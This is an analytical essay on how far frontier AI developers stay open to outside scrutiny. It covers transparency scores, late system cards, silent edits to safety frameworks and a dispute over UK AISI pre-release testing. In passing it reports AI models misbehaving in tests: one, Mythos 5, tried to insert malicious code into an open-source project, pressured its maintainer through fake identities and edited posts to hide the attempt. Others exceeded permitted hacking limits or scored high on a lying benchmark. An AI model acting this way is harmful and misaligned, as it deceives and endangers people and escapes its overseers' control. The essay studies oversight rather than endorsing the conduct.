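The researchers also changed which companies they scored. The four newcomers (Alibaba, DeepSeek, Midjourney and xAI) averaged only 21.5. Nine companies appear in both years:

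| Company | 2024 | 2025 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| IBM | 64 | 95 | +31 |
| Writer | 56 | 72 | +16 |
| Amazon | 41 | 39 | −2 |
| Anthropic | 51 | 46 | −5 |
| Google | 47 | 41 | −6 |
| AI21 Labs | 75 | 66 | −9 |
| OpenAI | 49 | 35 | −14 |
| Meta | 60 | 31 | −29 |
| Mistral | 55 | 18 | −37 |

The average for these nine fell from about 55 to 49. So around 11 of the 17 points come from the change of companies, and the harder questions probably explain part of the remaining six. The industry may have become somewhat less open, but the headline figure greatly exaggerates the change.

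The best evidence of a real decline is information that companies used to publish and no longer do. OpenAI named the company that supplied its computing power in 2024 but not in 2025. AI21 Labs stopped reporting the computing power, energy and carbon emissions involved in training. Meta used to give the number of chips it trained on, and now gives only the chip type and total hours. OpenAI described in some detail how it caught people misusing GPT-4, but published much less about this for its later model o3.

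Most of these withdrawals have little to do with whether a model is dangerous. Wan and colleagues suggest that copyright lawsuits discourage companies from describing their training data, and that companies see computing power as a competitive advantage. Google told them that exact figures could help rivals or attackers work out how it builds its models. Anthropic repeated one sentence about competitive advantage and intellectual property for 27 of the 100 questions. Google's reason is easier to assess because it explains how the disclosure would cause harm.

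The share of contacted companies that agreed to submit reports also fell, from 74 percent in 2024 to 30 percent in 2025, according to Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025). One company that declined said its staff were too busy, and another said it didn't consider itself an AI developer. Anthropic prepared a report in 2024 but not in 2025, though it discussed its 2025 scores with the researchers at length. Filling in a 100-question form takes real work, so a refusal is weak evidence that a company is hiding something.

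### Late and missing system cards

System cards report the results of safety tests, so a missing card is more relevant to concealment than a low transparency score. The table lists four cases.

| Model | Released | What was missing | The company's reply |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro | 25 March 2025 | A model card, for 22 days | The release was experimental, and a card would follow when the model became generally available |
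| OpenAI's GPT-4.1 | 14 April 2025 | A system card | GPT-4.1 was not a frontier model, so it would not get one |
| xAI's Grok 4 | 9 July 2025 | A model card, until 20 August | An adviser said xAI had tested for dangerous capabilities, but gave no results |
| Google's Deep Think update | 12 February 2026 | New published risk tests | Tests of the underlying model still applied; Google later said it had also run more |

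Google's description of Gemini 2.5 Pro as experimental was a weak excuse for the late model card, because the public could already use the model. The first card was also short, and a fuller one followed at the end of April. Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI is on the Decline* (2025) notes that the delay drew scrutiny from British lawmakers. That August, 60 of them signed an open letter accusing Google of breaking the promise to be open about model risks that it and other companies had made at the 2024 AI summit in Seoul. Google replied that it was keeping its commitments and that outside testers, including Britain's AI Security Institute, had checked the model. The documents it eventually published did not reveal a danger that would explain the delay.

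OpenAI had a better reason for releasing GPT-4.1 without a system card. Two days later it released o3, a more capable model, with a full card, and a month later it published some safety results for GPT-4.1. But a company can still choose which models need a system card by choosing which ones it calls "frontier".

xAI couldn't make that argument about Grok 4, which was its flagship and which Elon Musk presented as the smartest AI in the world. When the card appeared after six weeks, it showed the model outscoring human experts on a test of practical virology. Outsiders had therefore waited for information that mattered. On the other hand, xAI had disclosed nothing about the risks of its previous flagship, Grok 3, so the missing card was a broken promise (xAI had also signed up in Seoul) but not a change of habit.

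The Deep Think case is the most troubling of the four, although the account comes from a critic. Gallagher wrote *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments* for The Midas Project, a group that campaigns on AI companies' safety policies. Deep Think is a mode in which Gemini spends longer on hard problems. The updated version scored 84.6 percent on the ARC-AGI-2 reasoning test, compared with 31.1 percent for Gemini 3 Pro. Google's safety framework calls for new evaluations when an update brings "a material increase in performance".

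A Google spokesperson told The Midas Project that Deep Think ran on Gemini 3 Pro, so the existing evaluations applied. When asked again, Google added that further tests had shown the model was safe to launch. A week later it released Gemini 3.1 Pro with a new card. Gallagher infers that the updated Deep Think had been running on the new model all along. That would make the first reply wrong, but the timing alone doesn't prove it. Part of the jump in the score also came from extra thinking time, since an earlier version of Deep Think had already reached about 45 percent.

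In economic models of disclosure, a silent company's best excuse is that it has no evidence to show. Google and xAI lost that excuse when they said the tests had been done. The time needed to write up finished tests can explain a delay of days or a few weeks, but not why Google didn't at least summarise the extra Deep Think tests when asked about them.

### How often companies change promises without saying so

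An edited safety framework is harder to notice than a late card, because people are waiting for the card, while the edited framework looks complete. In *Silent Revision*, Zhu (2026) measured how often developers change these frameworks without identifying the change.

The collection covers twelve developers and contains 43 framework files and nine related documents. Seven of the developers had published at least two labelled versions, which gave 19 revisions. Zhu traced twelve of those revisions in full, one commitment at a time. A commitment is any statement of what the company will do, whether it uses "must" or only "may".

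A change is material if it affects a commitment's scope, its trigger, who acts, how binding it is, what the company discloses or what follows from a result. For each material change, Zhu asked what someone would learn from reading only the company's own account of the revision, such as a changelog or a blog post:

- The change is announced if the reader would learn that this commitment had changed and in which direction.
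- It is partially announced if the account mentions the commitment, or the group it belongs to, without giving the direction or substance.
- It is silent if the account doesn't identify it at all.

Microsoft only partly announced a change to one of its promises. It used to promise that every six months it would discuss how its framework might need to improve, but changed this to at least every twelve months. In its changelog, Microsoft wrote that it was adjusting the "update cadence", without saying that the reviews would be less frequent.

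There are two versions of the silent revision rate:

strict rate = (silent changes + partially announced changes) / all material changes

lenient rate = silent changes / all material changes

The eight traced revisions for which companies published an account contained 392 material changes. Of these, 118 were silent and 134 were partially announced. The strict rate, which counts both groups, is 64 percent (252/392). The lenient rate, which counts only the silent changes, is 30 percent (118/392).

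| Revision | Material changes | Strict rate | Lenient rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, 1.0 to 2.0 | 79 | 56% | 15% |
| Anthropic, 2.2 to 3.0 | 86 | 67% | 31% |
| OpenAI, beta to 2 | 42 | 57% | 24% |
| Google DeepMind, 2.0 to 3.0 | 32 | 75% | 41% |
| Google DeepMind, 3.0 to 3.1 | 27 | 48% | 11% |
| Meta, 1.1 to 2 | 81 | 67% | 42% |
| Microsoft, 1 to 2026 | 21 | 86% | 62% |
| Naver, 2024 to 2.0 | 24 | 71% | 25% |

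xAI made the other four traced revisions and published no account of any of them, so the rates leave out the 88 material changes they contain. Counting those changes as silent would raise the strict rate to 71 percent and the lenient rate to 43 percent.

Long explanations were not always complete. Anthropic's account of version 3.0 was more than 14,000 words long, while Google DeepMind's best result came from a list of about 360 words. Companies that listed more separate changes tended to have lower strict rates, but eight revisions are too few to measure this well.

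Zhu also found nine cases in which companies replaced a file without giving it a new version number. Nearly all the edits were trivial, such as spelling corrections, but Meta made two material changes in one file. One narrowed the whole framework so that it no longer covered models that merely matched the best existing ones.

### Are the silent changes the bad ones?

Of 306 material changes to existing commitments, 230 (75 percent) weakened the commitment, removed it or moved it to another document. This count excludes 173 new commitments. With those included, those 230 changes were just under half of all material changes. Zhu counted a change as a weakening even if it also strengthened the commitment in another way. Without these mixed cases, the share of changes to existing commitments that were weakenings falls from 75 to 70 percent.

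Under the strict standard, 70 percent of weakenings were silent, compared with 52 percent of strengthenings. Weakenings were also more often silent in seven of the eight revisions. Under the lenient standard, the figures were nearly equal, at 33 and 30 percent. Companies left weakenings out of their accounts about as often as strengthenings, but were more likely to describe weakenings vaguely.

Google DeepMind, for example, had defined one danger level as AI progress accelerating substantially, "e.g. 2x", from the rates of 2020 to 2024. The next version of the definition dropped the number and referred only to "historical rates", which makes it harder to say when a model has reached the level. In its announcement, the company said it had "sharpened" its definitions.

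Language models did most of the coding, which is the main weakness of the research. Versions of Anthropic's Claude made the first pass and the reliability checks, although Anthropic was one of the companies studied. Zhu wrote the rules and settled the disputed cases, and no other person independently coded the changes. Two other Claude models coded a sample of 50 commitments. They agreed closely with the final codes on what had changed, but their agreement on whether the company had announced the change was below the level researchers usually require even for tentative conclusions.

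Coders disagreed mostly about whether a change was announced or only partially announced, and the results depend heavily on how they classify vague accounts. A review of disputed cases cut the lenient rate from 53 to 30 percent, while the strict rate fell only from 67 to 64 percent. The unit of counting also matters, since the strict rate drops to 49 percent if one announced change is enough for a whole section of a framework to count as announced.

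Zhu also has no comparison group, since nobody has measured whether banks and drug companies explain their own policy changes any better. Zhu suggests that the people who write changelogs may simply be proud of what they have added, and doesn't infer that anyone meant to hide anything. Because roughly two thirds of changes across the industry are poorly explained, one unexplained change is weak evidence about the company that made it.

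### Anthropic's pause and OpenAI's outside access

In its first safety framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy of 2023, Anthropic promised to pause training or delay a release if its safety measures fell behind its models' abilities. In version 3.0, published in February 2026, it dropped the general promise to pause unilaterally. It now promises to delay only if it is clearly ahead of its rivals, and only until it no longer has a significant lead or until it can make a strong case that the risk of catastrophe is contained.

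Anthropic announced and explained this change. Its chief scientist, Jared Kaplan, said the company couldn't make such promises alone while competitors were "blazing ahead". Holden Karnofsky, who helped design the original policy, said the old rules had created "an enormous amount of pressure to declare our systems lack relevant capabilities". A finding that a model was dangerous could have forced the company into a ruinous slowdown. He added that he didn't think Anthropic had made any unreasonable judgements as a result.

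Karnofsky's explanation is that Anthropic's old rules had tempted it to underrate its own models. This is fairly credible because it reflects badly on the old arrangement, and a company looking for a flattering excuse would be unlikely to offer it. It is also a reason to want outside checks on Anthropic's earlier judgements.

The announcement was long, but even under the lenient standard it left out 27 of the revision's 86 material changes. For example, Anthropic dropped a promise to keep a list of capabilities that might need stronger safeguards. It also moved its commitments on security audits to another document, in less detail, without telling readers where they had gone.

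Anthropic didn't publish a redline (a copy of the document with every edit marked) for version 3.0, the largest revision, though it did for five of the other seven. The reason may be innocent, because a redline of a complete rewrite marks almost every line and is hard to read, but a list of the dropped promises would have solved that problem.

OpenAI's case is smaller but concerns outside scrutiny directly. The first version of its Preparedness Framework, from December 2023, said that OpenAI would "continue to enable external research and government access" for model releases. The April 2025 version kept only a discretionary clause on third-party evaluation, and this change isn't among the twelve items in its changelog. OpenAI said in general terms that the new version focused on the most important risks and gave clearer guidance, but that doesn't explain why it loosened this promise.

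OpenAI did list other unpopular changes, including item 11, which said it might adjust its safeguards if a rival released a high-risk system without comparable protection. A company determined to hide its retreats would probably have left that out too.

OpenAI's later conduct also counts in its favour. It kept inviting outside testers, gave METR more time with its models, and in late 2026 let four organisations work inside the company. Outside access didn't weaken after OpenAI weakened its promise, but the change still mattered because OpenAI could now end that access without breaking its framework.

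### When a company rereads its own rules

A company can also loosen a promise by reinterpreting it. In February 2026 OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, the first model it had classed as "High" in hacking ability. Critics said that OpenAI's framework required safeguards against misaligned behaviour for a model with that rating. OpenAI acknowledged in its safety report that its measures might not appear to meet the standard. It argued that the wording was ambiguous and that it had meant the rule only for models that could also work independently for long periods. According to Gallagher, OpenAI said it had no robust way to measure a model's ability to work independently for that long.

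Two outside commentators, Zvi Mowshowitz and the former OpenAI employee Steven Adler, concluded that the wording wasn't ambiguous. Companies sometimes draft rules badly, and OpenAI disclosed the problem in its own report. But OpenAI's interpretation of the wording made the safeguards depend on a condition that nobody could reliably test.

xAI went further. In August 2025 it adopted a rule against deploying a system that lied at least half the time on a test called MASK. About a week later it released Grok Code Fast 1, which scored 71.9 percent. xAI said the rule didn't apply because the model was for coding. A later model, Grok 4.1 Thinking, scored 49 percent, just inside the limit. In June 2026, as Zhu records, xAI replaced the numerical limit with a general statement about judging whether risks were acceptable, and published no account of the revision.

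That sequence is more suspicious than an isolated silent edit, because xAI removed the number that outsiders could check after one model had failed the test and a second had barely passed. An honest company might well decide that MASK was a poor test, but it could say so in a sentence.

### What the law requires when a framework changes

California's SB 53 requires large developers that materially change their frameworks to publish the new version and a justification within 30 days. The EU's Code of Practice requires signatories to review their frameworks at least once a year and send each update to the AI Office within five business days, with a changelog stating how and why the framework changed.

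Neither set of rules requires a developer to list every commitment it changed. A developer could loosen ten promises, explain that it had made its safeguards more flexible, and arguably comply. Zhu proposes requiring companies to list each material change and its direction. The strict rate was 60 percent for the three revisions completed before SB 53 took effect and 67 percent for the five completed afterwards. Eight revisions are too few to tell whether the law had any effect, but the rate shows no sign of improvement.

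Companies can also choose which document the law applies to. Shortly before SB 53 took effect, Anthropic published a separate Frontier Compliance Framework to satisfy it. Gallagher describes the framework as much thinner than the Responsible Scaling Policy. The policy's stronger and more detailed commitments remained voluntary, so breaking them carries no legal penalty. A company has an ordinary reason to keep the two documents separate, because lawyers advise against making ambitious goals legally binding.

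Anthropic's compliance document has an itemised changelog, which is more than the Californian law requires. But Zhu couldn't find the three earlier versions on the company's website, so readers can't check the changelog against them. Anthropic could restore the old versions with almost no effort.

### Why insiders matter

A company decides what to publish, but its employees may know what it left out. The Association of Certified Fraud Examiners' 2024 survey found that tips exposed 43 percent of the frauds its members had investigated, more than three times as many as any other method. More than half of the tips came from employees.

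Tips matter less in exposing frauds by large companies, but they still help. In 2010 Alexander Dyck, Adair Morse and Luigi Zingales published a study of 216 alleged frauds at large American companies. Employees had exposed 17 percent, more than auditors (10 percent) or the SEC (7 percent). In health care, where whistleblowers can often claim a share of the money the government recovers, employees exposed 41 percent of cases, compared with 14 percent in other industries. How much insiders reveal therefore depends partly on what they stand to lose or gain by speaking.

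Outside scrutiny of AI developers probably depends more on insiders' honesty than scrutiny of most companies does, because outsiders may not even know that an internal model exists. In June 2024, for example, Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, told The New York Times that Microsoft had tested an early version of GPT-4 in India without the approval of a joint safety board. Microsoft first denied this, then confirmed it. Nobody reported serious harm from the test, but without an insider the public might never have learned that the companies had bypassed their own safety procedure.

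### OpenAI's exit agreements

In May 2024 Kelsey Piper reported in Vox that OpenAI had been asking departing staff to promise never to criticise it. The agreement also barred them from revealing that it existed. Those who refused to sign risked losing their vested equity, a stake in the company that they had already earned. Kokotajlo refused, though he risked losing most of his family's wealth.

Sam Altman said that OpenAI had never taken back anyone's vested equity, that the clause should never have existed, and that he hadn't known about it. Vox then published company documents, signed by Altman, that gave OpenAI the power to take equity back. He may have signed them without reading them closely. About a week after the first report, OpenAI told former staff that it was releasing them from the promise and would not cancel their equity. It also removed the clause from its standard exit papers.

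Many American companies ask departing employees to promise not to criticise them, usually in return for severance pay, so such a clause alone is weak evidence that a developer is avoiding scrutiny. OpenAI's version was unusual because it was secret and put at risk something the employees already owned. Trade secrets can't justify a ban on criticism, since a confidentiality agreement already protects them.

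The secrecy also made it harder to interpret former staff's silence. Outsiders might be somewhat reassured if 20 safety researchers leave a company and none of them complains. But their silence is not evidence that things are fine if all 20 have signed a promise not to complain, and when that promise is secret, outsiders don't know to ignore the silence.

Still, OpenAI included these terms in its standard paperwork for people in many jobs, which suggests a general wish to avoid criticism more than an attempt to hide one finding. Its quick reversal also counts somewhat in its favor, although it came only after the press exposed the agreements. That July, whistleblowers complained to the SEC that OpenAI's staff agreements had also illegally discouraged people from going to regulators. OpenAI replied that its policies protected employees' right to do so.

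### The subpoenas to critics

In 2025 OpenAI subpoenaed documents from at least seven nonprofit groups that had criticised it, including the Future of Life Institute, The Midas Project and Encode, which had campaigned for SB 53. At the time, OpenAI was in a lawsuit with Elon Musk, a co-founder who had become a competitor, over its plan to change from nonprofit control to a more conventional company structure.

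Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, said the company wanted to know whether Musk was funding or coordinating with the groups. That was a legitimate question to ask at least some of them. Encode had filed a brief supporting part of Musk's case, and Musk had given money to the Future of Life Institute. Kwon also pointed out subpoenas are a normal part of litigation.

The breadth of the demands is harder to defend. Nathan Calvin, Encode's general counsel, said a sheriff's deputy had come to his home with a subpoena for his private messages about SB 53, a bill that had little to do with OpenAI's corporate structure. Tyler Johnston, founder of the Midas Project, said his group had no funding from Musk and that OpenAI had asked for its communications with journalists and officials. OpenAI could have answered its stated question by requesting only funding records and contacts with Musk.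 Joshua Achiam, then OpenAI's head of mission alignment, wrote publicly that the episode "doesn't seem great".

The subpoenas are evidence that OpenAI was willing to put heavy pressure on critics, who may have to spend scarce money on lawyers. They are poor evidence that it was concealing a safety problem, because the groups were mostly campaigning about laws and OpenAI's corporate structure, and none had access to its unreleased models.

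### Similar conduct at other developers

Anthropic had used similar exit terms on a smaller scale. In July 2024, after a former employee disclosed one such agreement, co-founder Sam McCandlish acknowledged that some severance agreements had included promises not to criticise the company. He said Anthropic no longer routinely used these promises and that people who had signed were free to raise safety concerns. Unlike OpenAI's terms, these did not threaten equity that staff had already earned, as far as anyone has reported.

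In late 2020, Google managers told Timnit Gebru, who co-led a team on AI ethics, to withdraw a paper on the risks of large language models or take Google employees' names off it. Google said the paper ignored relevant research. Gebru replied with conditions for staying, which Google treated as a resignation. She said Google had fired her. The paper came out the following year and drew mainly on published research, so Google had been trying to avoid association with an unwelcome argument rather than to protect a secret.

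In February 2025 xAI told an engineer, Benjamin De Kraker, to delete a post or lose his job. The post gave his personal ranking of AI models for coding and placed the unreleased Grok 3 below some of OpenAI's models. He resigned. By his account, xAI objected that the post revealed confidential information, although Musk had already talked about Grok 3 in public.

None of these disputes exposed a hidden danger in a model, so a restraint on staff or critics is weak evidence that a developer is hiding one. Such restraints do make the absence of complaints less reassuring, and when a developer has a record of punishing criticism, outsiders should give little weight to its staff's silence.

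## How can evasion be told apart from an innocent reason?

A developer that turns an evaluator away will usually give an innocent reason or none, and outsiders can't see its motive. But a genuine reason normally affects more than one decision, and outsiders can look for its other effects. A company worried about theft, for example, will tighten its rules for customers and contractors as well as for evaluators.

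### What innocent reasons leave behind

| Innocent reason | What outsiders should expect to see | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Protecting the model's weights | The developer tightens security for everyone and offers tests on its own premises or over a remote connection | Evaluators lose remote access that customers keep |
| Keeping dangerous information from spreading | Evaluators can still run tests but publish less detail | The developer refuses a government laboratory that already handles secrets |
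| Protecting trade secrets | The developer withholds training details and redacts reports | It also refuses simple question-and-answer tests |
| Cost or lack of staff | Several evaluators lose time at once, and the developer offers a later date | It drops one evaluator and takes on another that needs as much help |
| A poor evaluator | The developer complained before the results came in, and hires a better evaluator | The first complaint follows an unwelcome result |
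| Legal limits before a share offering | The company goes quiet on many subjects, then resumes | It keeps publicising its good results |
| A government order | The order affects other outsiders or other developers, and an official confirms it | Rivals under the same order still work with the evaluator |

A developer can often deal with the first three concerns without ending the tests. An evaluator that sends questions to a model remotely never holds the model's weights, so fear of theft is a poor reason to refuse that kind of test, though it is a much better reason to refuse white-box access.

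The share-offering excuse is easy to overstate. American securities law limits what a company may say publicly before it sells shares, because publicity can amount to an improper offer to investors. That could explain a bland statement or a postponed blog post. It wouldn't explain refusing a private test by a government body, since the test doesn't offer shares to anyone. The law also requires the company to tell investors about its important risks. No AI developer is publicly known to have cited a share offering as its reason for turning an evaluator away.

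Government orders are harder to assess because a developer may not feel free to mention one. Outsiders then have to infer that an order exists from who else lost access.

### Tests that separate the two

Timing, which people tend to notice first, is weak evidence of retaliation when an evaluator publishes often, because many innocent withdrawals will also happen to come soon after an unwelcome finding. Suppose an evaluator publishes four unwelcome findings a year, evenly spaced, and "soon after" means within six weeks. Those periods cover 24 of the year's 52 weeks, so about 46 percent of innocent withdrawals will fall in them by chance. If 70 percent of strategic withdrawals also fall in them, this timing is only about 1.5 times as likely for a strategic withdrawal as for an innocent one (a likelihood ratio of 0.70/0.46).

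Selectivity is a more useful sign, provided that outsiders check what the excluded evaluators have in common. It is a bad sign if a developer drops only its harshest critic, but if it drops everyone outside one country, or everyone without a certain security certificate, that rule is probably the real reason.

A developer that objects to one evaluator can hire another. The replacement is equivalent only if it has similar skill and access and is as free to publish its findings. A consultancy that tests the same model but reports privately to the developer would be a poor substitute for an institute that publishes.

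Outsiders should also ask whether anyone else can check the developer's reason. If the developer cites a government order, for example, the government can confirm it, but outsiders have no way to check a statement like "We have changed our priorities."

The most revealing test is probably whether the developer accepts an offer of safer access. If a developer fears that an evaluator's computers are insecure, the evaluator can offer to work at the developer's office on the developer's machines. The developer loses little by accepting, so it needs another reason to refuse. These offers are usually private, which makes the test hard for outsiders to apply.

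Comparing a developer with a competitor is useful only if both face the same conditions. If the competitor still admits the evaluator, the developer's cost or legal excuses are less believable, unless the competitor's model is less dangerous or isn't covered by the order the developer cites.

Finally, if the developer restores access when the stated problem ends, the reason was probably genuine. Outsiders learn less if access returns only after bad publicity. This test also comes too late to help anyone who has to decide in the meantime.

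### When the testing body goes quiet

Public test results can stop appearing while developers are still submitting their models. On 9 June 2026 The Wall Street Journal reported that Trump administration officials had told CAISI, the US government's testing body, to pause its public reports on AI models. Gizmodo's summary of the story, *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*, linked the instruction to growing concern that people could misuse advanced models for cyberattacks or biological weapons. The pause was to last while the administration carried out the president's new order on pre-release reviews. CAISI would apparently keep testing models and working with other agencies.

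The Journal relied on unnamed sources, and a White House spokeswoman told it only that many agencies were contributing to the president's AI agenda. But politicians from both parties later wrote to the administration about the halt. On 30 June Senator Ted Budd, a Republican, asked for CAISI to resume publishing (Office of Senator Ted Budd, *Budd Calls for CAISI to Resume Publishing Research on Frontier AI Models*, 2026). In August Congressman Khanna, a Democrat, asked the commerce secretary about CAISI's "recent cessation" of publishing on propaganda and censorship in Chinese models (Khanna, 2026).

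This halt deprived the public of information without any developer having to choose it. The *CAISI Letter* (2026) from the Office of Senator Ted Budd notes that CAISI had published an evaluation of the Chinese company DeepSeek's V4 Pro model on 1 May. DeepSeek plainly had no say in the White House's decision. Outsiders can recognise this kind of halt because results for every developer stop at once. When only one developer withdraws, the testing body can still publish results for the others.

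The halt also made CAISI a worse substitute for other evaluators. A developer could truthfully report that the US government had tested its model, but the public would not learn what the government had found.

Sean Cairncross, the National Cyber Director, was one of the officials who gave CAISI the instruction. Later in June, his office and one other asked OpenAI to limit the release of GPT-5.6, according to Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026). In September, his office was involved in a dispute over British access to American models, which is the best recent case for trying the tests.

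### August: the unwelcome finding

The hacking tests in which OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol went beyond its limits also involved Anthropic's Mythos 5. Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) ran them in late July 2026 and published the results on 4 August. In Mythos 5's most serious misbehaviour, according to AISI's *Incident Report* (2026), the model first tried to insert malicious code into a real open-source project. It created fake identities to pressure the maintainer into accepting the code, and when someone challenged it in public, it edited its earlier posts to look harmless. The attempt failed, and AISI found no evidence of real-world harm.

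Mythos 5 exceeded the permitted limits in nine of its 43 runs (21 percent), compared with one of 35 (3 percent) for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. The comparison made the report especially awkward for Anthropic, although most of the bad behaviour came from one sustained effort by a single agent.

The institute's access had not yet changed. Around that time, Britain's AI minister said the institute received almost every frontier model before release, as Sandle reported for Reuters. Anthropic had also disclosed on 30 July that its models had broken into three companies' systems during other tests, so it wasn't trying to hide all behaviour of this kind.

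An observer using the earlier illustrative base rate would have estimated a 10 percent chance that Anthropic was trying to hide something from the institute. The finding gave Anthropic a possible motive to withdraw, but every developer with an imperfect model has such a motive.

### September: a model for Americans only

Anthropic updated Fable and Mythos on 1 September. Anyone could use Fable 5.1, but only certain US organisations could use Mythos 5.1, which had looser safeguards for security and biology work, according to eWeek's *Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1* (2026). Anthropic also said it was working with the US government to extend access to more partners at home and abroad, the technology site tbreak reported.

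The restriction to US organisations was the best public clue in the affair, and it appeared a week before the dispute began. Earlier in the year, Anthropic had extended its programme for Mythos-class models to about 150 more organisations in over fifteen countries, according to its page *Claude Mythos 5.2*. The restriction excluded any foreign members of that programme as well as the institute. Those members hadn't embarrassed Anthropic, and it had a commercial interest in serving them.

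Events in June gave observers more reason to suspect the government. RUSI's *Gatekeeping the Frontier* recounts that the directive that made Anthropic take Mythos 5 offline that month covered foreign nationals anywhere, including those Anthropic employed. The Commerce Department lifted the restrictions on 30 June, but in mid-July Constantin (2026) reported in *The White House is now deciding who gets access to frontier AI* that the administration was still dictating which companies could have new models from Anthropic and OpenAI.

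The Financial Times then reported that Anthropic had not given Mythos 5.1 to the British institute for testing before release. Kelly's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body* (2026), which summarised the story on 9 September, said that similar US organisations had received the model. This was the first time Anthropic had left the institute out. IBTimes UK's *Anthropic Withholds Mythos 5.1 From UK Agency* (2026) reported that the company gave no explanation and that other developers were still letting the institute test their models before release. Ruberry's headline, *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns* (2026), implied that Anthropic had made a free choice.

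Someone who knew only these facts had good reason to be suspicious. As in the earlier example, the withdrawal itself raises the odds of evasion from 1:9 to 4:9. The timing multiplies those odds by 1.5, which makes them 6:9, or a 40 percent probability. Suppose this person assigned a 20 percent probability to a government restriction and 40 percent to all other innocent reasons.

The limit to US organisations should have changed those figures considerably. Such a limit would be very likely if the government was behind the exclusion, and less likely if Anthropic wanted only to avoid the institute, because it could have done that without losing its other foreign partners. If the limit was four times as likely under a government restriction as under the alternatives, the figure for a government restriction rises from 20 to 80, while those for evasion and for anything else stay at 40. Dividing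 by the new total of 160 gives 25 percent for evasion, 50 percent for a government restriction and 25 percent for anything else.

The institute's own mistakes were the most plausible of the other innocent reasons. It admitted that some of its instructions had misled agents into believing the task had no permitted solution. It also hadn't monitored the tests as they ran, and had been too slow to reconsider the risk of open internet access as models improved. A developer could reasonably have asked it to fix these problems before testing a more capable model.

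But Anthropic didn't give that reason, and its record would have made doing so awkward. On the same day as the news reports, Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) described four break-ins during hacking tests that one of its own partners had built and mistakenly connected to the internet. Anthropic had been collecting transcripts of such tests to share with METR, and it promised to analyse the institute's transcripts of Mythos 5 too. This is some evidence that Anthropic did not generally want to avoid outsiders.

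### The White House request

On 24 September Politico reported that the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to give the UK AI Security Institute new models until the US government had tested them. Stan (2026) reports in *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* that the request came from the National Cyber Director's office and that a British official confirmed the story to Bloomberg the next day. A senior American official explained that the models came from American companies and that "this has been our policy with every new frontier model that comes out".

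There is good evidence that the White House made the request, because Politico had two sources and one was the official defending the policy, according to Deccan Chronicle's *White House Asks OpenAI, Anthropic To Hold Models From British Testers* (2026). The request also covered OpenAI, whose model had behaved much better than Anthropic's in the institute's July tests. A government reacting only to Anthropic's embarrassment would have had little reason to include OpenAI.

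The report might justify another likelihood ratio of 4 in favour of the government explanation. A higher ratio would count the same evidence twice, because the June restrictions and the limit to US organisations had already suggested that officials were involved. The chance of evasion falls to 10 percent, with 80 percent for the government explanation and 10 percent for other reasons.

Four days later, AISI's *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026) complicated the comparison with OpenAI. OpenAI had clearly given the institute the model to test before its public release, and the findings were unwelcome. In the institute's simulations, the model attempted forbidden attacks more often than two older OpenAI models.

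This doesn't necessarily contradict the American official's statement that the policy applied to every new frontier model, because the institute may have tested Astra before the request or after American officials had finished their own review. The publication date doesn't show when the testing took place, so it shouldn't have changed the estimate much.

### October: access returns

On 11 October the Telegraph reported that the Trump administration had reversed its decision. Developers could again share models with the institute before release, according to The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models* (2026). Butcher's *UK to call for AI security as White House reverses ban* (2026) adds that the change followed private lobbying by Britain's AI minister and applied to Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind.

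The reversal is good evidence that a government restriction had existed, but that was already fairly clear. It allowed developers to share their models but did not require them to, so it provides little evidence of why Anthropic had withheld Mythos 5.1.

Anthropic's conduct afterwards is better evidence. On 23 October it published *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) alongside the institute's own investigation of Mythos 5. AISI (2026) treated the episode partly as a failure of the model to act as intended, which was unflattering to Anthropic. Reviewing an old incident is easier than submitting a new model, so this deserves only limited weight. If a developer trying to evade the institute would have been half as likely to publish such a review as one with an innocent reason, the chance of evasion falls to about 5 percent.

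| Date | What the observer knew | Evasion | Government restriction | Another innocent reason |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 August | The unwelcome finding, with no change in access | 10% | – | – |
| 9 September | The institute's exclusion, from the headlines alone | 40% | 20% | 40% |
| 9 September | The same, plus the limit to US organisations | 25% | 50% | 25% |
| 25 September | The White House request | 10% | 80% | 10% |
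| 12 October | The reported reversal | 10% | 80% | 10% |
| 23 October | The two analyses of Mythos 5 | 5% | 84% | 11% |

Someone who had trusted Anthropic less and started at 30 percent would have reached 72 percent from the headlines alone. The limit to US organisations would have lowered that to 56 percent, the White House request to 30 percent, and the October analyses to about 18 percent. The two observers would still disagree, but the same evidence would have moved both far from their first reactions.

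### Which tests misled

| Test | On 9 September | By late October |
|---|---|---|
| Timing | The release without British testing came four weeks after the institute's report | Nobody had shown a connection |
| Selectivity | US organisations had the model and the British institute did not | The dividing line was nationality |
| Replacement | Similar US organisations had access, but CAISI had reportedly stopped publishing | No known replacement offered the same public reporting |
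| Checkable reason | Anthropic had given none for excluding the institute | Officials in both countries had confirmed a request |
| Safer access | Nobody had reported an offer or a refusal | Still unknown |
| Competitors | Other developers still admitted the institute | The request also covered OpenAI |
| Return | Too early to judge | The US government had reportedly allowed it |

The four-week gap between the finding and the restriction was the most misleading evidence. Anthropic was releasing models every few months, and the institute had been examining most of them, so almost any new restriction would have followed some recent finding.

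The comparison with competitors was also misleading at first. Anthropic looked unusual because other developers were still giving models to the institute. But outsiders didn't yet know about the White House request, or whether those developers had a model with similar capabilities and similarly loose safeguards. Two weeks later, they learned that OpenAI had received the same request.

The institute had published embarrassing results and then lost access, while American bodies that seemed friendlier kept theirs. This selectivity misled anyone who looked only at the institute. It was part of a much larger group that lacked the model, and most of that group had never tested Anthropic's models.

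Anthropic's silence deserved some weight, but less than usual. If the government had asked for the restriction, a public explanation might have caused trouble with the officials whose approval Anthropic needed to widen access. Anthropic may have felt unable to say more than the sentence about coordinating with the US government.

The replacement test still gives a worrying result, whatever Anthropic's motive was. American bodies might have tested Mythos 5.1 as well as the British institute would have, but the public can't learn from a private test for the US government what it would have learned from the institute's report. Outsiders could reasonably complain about that loss without accusing Anthropic of causing it.

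### What remains unknown about the first decision

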